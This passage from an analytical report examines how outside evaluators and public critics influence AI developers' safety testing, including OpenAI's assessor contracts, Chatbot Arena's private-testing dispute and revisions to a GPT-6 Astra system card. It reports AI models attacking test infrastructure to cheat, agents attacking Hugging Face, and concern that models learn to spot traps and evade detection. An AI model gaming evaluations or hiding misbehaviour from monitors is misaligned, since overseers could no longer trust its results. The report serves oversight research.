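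| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms show how detailed these bargains can be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers of the final reports can therefore check for a compromised result by counting refusals and redactions and noting whether they cluster around one question.

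Thezvi calls the four assessors good choices but thinks they get much less access than Altman promised. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but these limits come largely from the published terms.

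Short visits can weaken an investigation even when nobody interferes. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Anthropic has therefore largely kept its promise for one evaluator, while OpenAI has started a more limited programme. Transluce's assessment could reveal the most about how OpenAI tests its models, because it examines the tests themselves. The two organisations also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include how evaluation results affect release decisions.

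### Critics who take jobs

A critic who joins a developer's staff can see more than any visitor and can argue for changes to a test before anyone runs it. The public rarely learns whether these arguments lead to changes.

Two researchers' experience at OpenAI shows the risks. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, then at the UK institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a paper that urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Both later joined OpenAI. In October 2026 the company dismissed them and a colleague, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

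Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. But the dismissals may have discouraged other employees from speaking to evaluators, and Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to. Even with a good contract, an embedded evaluator learns less if the employees it interviews fear for their jobs.

### Does collaboration select agreeable critics?

The main objection to all these arrangements is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own critics and may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses them. Anthropic's tiers could strengthen this pressure. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after seeing SecureBio's first review, so SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable in the meantime.

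METR's record is evidence against a strong form of the objection. METR had employee-like access five months after its critical review of Anthropic's report on automated research. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and publicly reported finding weaknesses. OpenAI chose METR as an assessor the following month. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, so an evaluator with access can also withhold its approval. But these are only two organisations, and there is no such record for critics whom developers never invited.

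Developers may influence the result more through the questions they allow than through the people they choose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. An evaluator doing this starts from the developer's claims and may miss problems the developer didn't raise. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work is narrower.

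The best reply is that some flaws can't be seen from outside. Nobody without access to o3's hidden reasoning could have counted how often it mentioned a test. METR makes a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model behaves better, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection, and METR says a normal test before release can't distinguish the two.

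When an evaluator working inside a company reports a serious fault, the company's role in choosing the evaluator gives little reason to doubt the finding, since the company would have preferred a better result. A clean report deserves more suspicion, particularly if the developer set the scope. It becomes more convincing when an evaluator who has no agreement with the company finds the same thing in the released model. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But such tests cannot cover a model that a company uses only internally.

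## Using public pressure

Critics can publish their findings without a developer's invitation and leave customers, journalists and rivals to react. *Actionable Auditing* suggested that companies may fix a fault quickly once a critic has publicly named them. This should be more likely when the critique names the developer and describes a specific fault that anyone can check, when it reaches an audience whose opinion the developer needs, and when the developer would rather fix the fault than bear the embarrassment.

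Five disputes since January 2025 provide a rough test of this idea. The table has separate grades for developers and benchmark maintainers, because they often respond differently to the same critique.

| Dispute | Critics went public | Response and time taken | Developer's grade | Maintainer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath's funding | January 2025 | Epoch AI apologised by January 21 | OpenAI: none on record | Acknowledgement |
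| Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry | April 2025 | LMArena announced a retest two days after the launch | Meta: acknowledgement | Testing change |
| Private tests on Chatbot Arena | Late April 2025 | LMArena began listing retired models about seven weeks later | None on record | Reporting change |
| No safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro | After its launch on March 5, 2026 | None on record | OpenAI: none on record | Not applicable |
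| Claims in the GPT-6 Astra system card | September 2026 | OpenAI revised the card six days after publishing it | OpenAI: reporting change | Not applicable |

### The wrong Llama on the leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The model quickly took second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and Meta advertised its score of 1,417. Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the company had entered an "experimental chat version", tuned for conversation, which the public could not use. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that two days after the launch, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

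LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and promised to test the public version of Maverick, according to a statement reproduced in Willison (2025). Tech Edition reported in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* that this version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

This dispute met every condition for effective pressure. Anyone could compare the two model names, software developers were relying on the ranking to choose a model, and LMArena only had to run a different version. Meta conceded little. A spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and an executive denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

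Nine months later, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His account supports the critics, but it doesn't show that Meta has since changed its practice.

LMArena took longer to change its rules than to retest the model. By April 2026, the organisation, now called Arena, required developers that launch a model on its site before releasing it elsewhere to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical (Arena, 2026). Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. The rule closely fits the Llama 4 problem. The evidence that the dispute prompted it is moderate, because LMArena promised new rules at the time but the policy doesn't mention Meta.

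### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Later in April 2025, a larger critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), challenged the leaderboard's rules. It analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few developers had privately tested many unnamed versions of a model and could then choose which one to release. Meta had tested 27 versions in one month before Llama 4.

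To see why this matters, it helps to know how the scores work. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of the votes. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so a developer that keeps the highest of many scores partly selects for luck. If N versions are equally good, the best one will on average score too high by:

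excess = m × SE

SE is the standard error of one score, and m is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 2.0 for 27 versions. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena gave these scores margins of 18 to 27 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is 9 to 14 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score 18 to 28 points too high on average.

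LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. It estimates the excess at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and objects that the paper's much larger figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. It adds that the excess disappears as people vote on the released model. This is correct, but the excess shrinks gradually. If a score combines 2,000 pre-release votes with 2,000 new ones, roughly half of the excess remains.

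Fresh votes also correct only for luck, not for the advantage a developer gains by training on the votes and conversations it receives from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

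LMArena and the paper also differ only slightly on open models' share of the data. LMArena said the paper put the share at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%, but the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%. The two sides were discussing corrections, so the paper may have changed in the meantime.

Both sides had interests at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere began private testing only to measure the effects of such testing for the study.

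Before publishing "The Leaderboard Illusion", the researchers tried a private approach. In November 2024 they asked LMArena why voters saw one of Cohere's models so rarely. The next month LMArena published a policy that promised consistent treatment, and the researchers believe their questions partly prompted it. They went public after seeing the differences in treatment continue.

The paper ends with five recommendations. The table compares them with the rules in force a year later.

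| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer sees the results of private tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No limit |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models to voters more fairly, favouring those with uncertain scores | Partly adopted: usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
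| List every retired model | Adopted |

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* dates the list of retired models to June 15, 2025. By September, LMArena (2025) was also marking scores as preliminary if they came from votes cast before a model's release. The paper's link to both changes is strong, because LMArena had announced them in its reply and credited its discussions with the authors. The link is weaker for a July change that gave less weight to votes on frequently shown models, because LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains the statistical reasons for it without mentioning the paper.

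LMArena adopted the recommendations it had least to lose by adopting. A cap on private tests, or a duty to publish them, could have driven away the developers whose models attract voters. LMArena also saw little wrong with private testing, and The Decoder quotes its argument that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison thought this missed the paper's point. If a developer releases whichever version scored highest, the published score is still the highest of many.

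LMArena may not have kept to one concession, its promise to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1, 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its September and April 2026 policies, LMArena promises only "portions" of the data. It may still publish more than that, but outsiders can no longer hold it to the earlier commitment.

The paper named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries of private testing. None of them is on record as publishing its private scores or stopping the tests. Singh and colleagues addressed all their recommendations to LMArena, so the developers could leave LMArena to respond.

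### Who paid for FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch AI, which built it, had not disclosed this until the day of the announcement. A new version of the benchmark's paper then included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support.

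In January a contractor for Epoch AI complained in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The contractor argued that the mathematicians had a right to know how their work might be used before agreeing to take part. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that its contract had barred it from telling them and that it should have negotiated harder.

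The dispute also exposed a problem with the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had received many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. It had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI had held back some problems to test models independently.

Epoch AI's apology and promise of more openness count as an acknowledgement. Its *Our funding* page now lists grants by date and amount, including $70,000 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. The dispute may have prompted this reporting change, but the list includes grants from as early as 2022, so Epoch AI may have started it before anyone complained.

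The pressure fell on Epoch AI because it depends on a reputation for independence and on mathematicians' willingness to write problems. OpenAI risked less, and neither news report describes any change there. Readers who know who paid for a benchmark still can't tell whether a model was trained on it. Epoch AI later corrected errors in FrontierMath's problems, but that was a separate matter.

### GPT-5.4 Pro and the missing results

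On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected in a LessWrong post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026). They argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research.

They discovered the problem by accident. While they were testing another model, an AI assistant ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper Thinking version. The mistake cost $6,000, but Pro did noticeably better, and they then found that it had no system card either.

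The post's title claims more than its authors could know, because they could see that the card left out Pro but not whether OpenAI had tested it privately. A reader also pointed out that Pro models probably use the same underlying model as Thinking, but use more computing power to work through a problem several times in parallel. OpenAI had described GPT-5 Pro this way in the GPT-5 system card, and had treated the results for the ordinary version as "strong proxies". The authors corrected the post and apologised for missing earlier discussions of the issue.

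They kept their recommendations, with some reason. In the same GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledged that the extra computing can raise scores. Because of this, and because the model was already close to a risk threshold, OpenAI also ran its biological tests on Pro. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed similar tests.

Several comments on the post discuss whether it made clear that Thinking had a system card. The authors replied, then reworded their summary. None of the comments is identified as coming from OpenAI, and no later change by the company is on record.

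Earlier critics may have had more success, though any influence they had did not last. When OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card, Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for frontier AI auditing, wrote that if the company had skipped a full assessment, it should say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's results on the charts. OpenAI's explanation and extra tests in the GPT-5 system card partly met both requests, but the evidence that the critics caused this is weak. OpenAI gave no such explanation for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro.

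Cost probably doesn't explain OpenAI's silence. A full set of safety tests would cost more than the $6,000 the authors spent on one benchmark, but OpenAI could have explained in a sentence, at almost no cost, why it had not repeated them. A better explanation is that the post addressed safety researchers, few of whom decide whether to buy the model. OpenAI also already had a plausible defence, which a reader had made on its behalf.

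### Revisions to the Astra card

OpenAI responded much faster to criticism of a document it had published. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, while the company was advertising Astra as the most aligned model available. The card's evidence included a test built from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, that gave models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding software. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

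The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the doubt that METR had raised about successors to GPT-5.6 Sol: Astra might only have learned which kinds of cheating the testers would catch. The formula for updating beliefs shows the difficulty:

new odds = old odds × P(no attacks | better aligned) / P(no attacks | better at spotting traps)

If both explanations predict almost no attacks, the fraction is close to 1, so the test barely changes the odds. Greenblatt asked OpenAI to release more information about its training methods and to allow outside review.

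*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a long review on LessWrong, includes his comments and OpenAI's answer. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, said the improvements came from general techniques that predated July's attack on Hugging Face. He conceded that the system card should have explained this better and called the omission "a miss".

OpenAI revised the card on September 9. In the new version, the company identifies tests it built after Astra's training and states that it did not create training exercises to target the ExploitGym test. It acknowledges that training penalised cheating on other tasks, and warns that a result of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere.

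OpenAI doesn't name any critic in the change log, but there is moderate evidence that criticism prompted these clarifications, because they supply much of the explanation that Chen admitted was missing. The evidence is weaker for a second revision made the same day. It concerns "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. OpenAI changed the section's name and text to stress that it counts only metagaming that the model puts into words. The LessWrong review calls for the same label, but it isn't clear whether the review appeared before the revision.

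On September 22, OpenAI reported that it had updated some of its alignment tests and run Astra on the new versions. OpenAI gave no reason for the updates in the log, so the evidence that critics influenced them is weak. The same day, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly. It didn't credit anyone for either change.

Other requests went unmet. Brundage wanted both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop calling their models the "most aligned" while so much remained uncertain. The revised card still describes Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", a narrower claim that Greenblatt thought was probably true. He got part of the outside review he wanted in November, when OpenAI brought in Transluce, though many others had asked for it too.

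### Changes in wording and changes in testing

Developers in these disputes mostly changed what they said about their tests. The clearest change in testing that followed from public criticism came from a benchmark maintainer, LMArena, which decided to run the public version of Maverick. A developer can rewrite a paragraph within days, while a new test takes longer and may produce a worse result. Maintainers also have more to lose from a charge of unfairness, since a benchmark is of little use if people don't trust it. They may give way to developers for the same reason, as ARC Prize did when it began to publish scores with the settings OpenAI had requested.

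Better disclosure is still useful. The revised Astra card makes it easier to see why the ExploitGym result is weak evidence than it was on September 3. But a developer that has added a caveat can keep using the same test and the same headline. *The Benchmark Trap* cites both Llama 4 and FrontierMath as warning signs, and observes that growing awareness of benchmarks' limits has not made developers promote their scores any less.

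Public pressure could also lead developers to publish less. Critics of the Astra card relied heavily on OpenAI's own admissions. OpenAI had reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and had included Apollo Research's view that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. GPT-5.2 Pro had no card, and Mahajan and his co-author found that safety researchers had largely ignored the gap. A developer that compared the two launches might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing than to disclose problems. It might draw a similar lesson from the Llama 4 dispute, in which Meta's fine print helped researchers discover the substitution.

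There are small signs of such a retreat. LMArena weakened its promise to share votes, and OpenAI removed a chart from the metagaming section "to reduce confusion". Neither change proves that criticism made either organization more secretive. OpenAI added examples of the model's reasoning when it removed the chart, and the revised card contains more explanation than the original. OpenAI also recorded the removal in a public log, which a company trying to hide something would probably have avoided.

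Critics can make the problem worse if no result would satisfy them. One reader of the Astra card complained that the LessWrong reviewer would have treated any figure as bad news. The reviewer answered that a fall in attacks of up to about 50–75% would have been reassuring, but that a fall to almost zero suggested the model had recognised the trap. This position is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if the reviewer had stated it before the result came out. Critics who say in advance what they would count as good news give developers a better reason to publish.

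Outside critics can also give developers more reason to publish safety results by testing released models themselves. A developer that left out its results would then have to expect someone else to publish them. Mahajan and his co-author propose that an existing organisation assign one to three people to run quick safety tests on new models whose developers have not published any. They expect cost to be the main obstacle but think funders would help.
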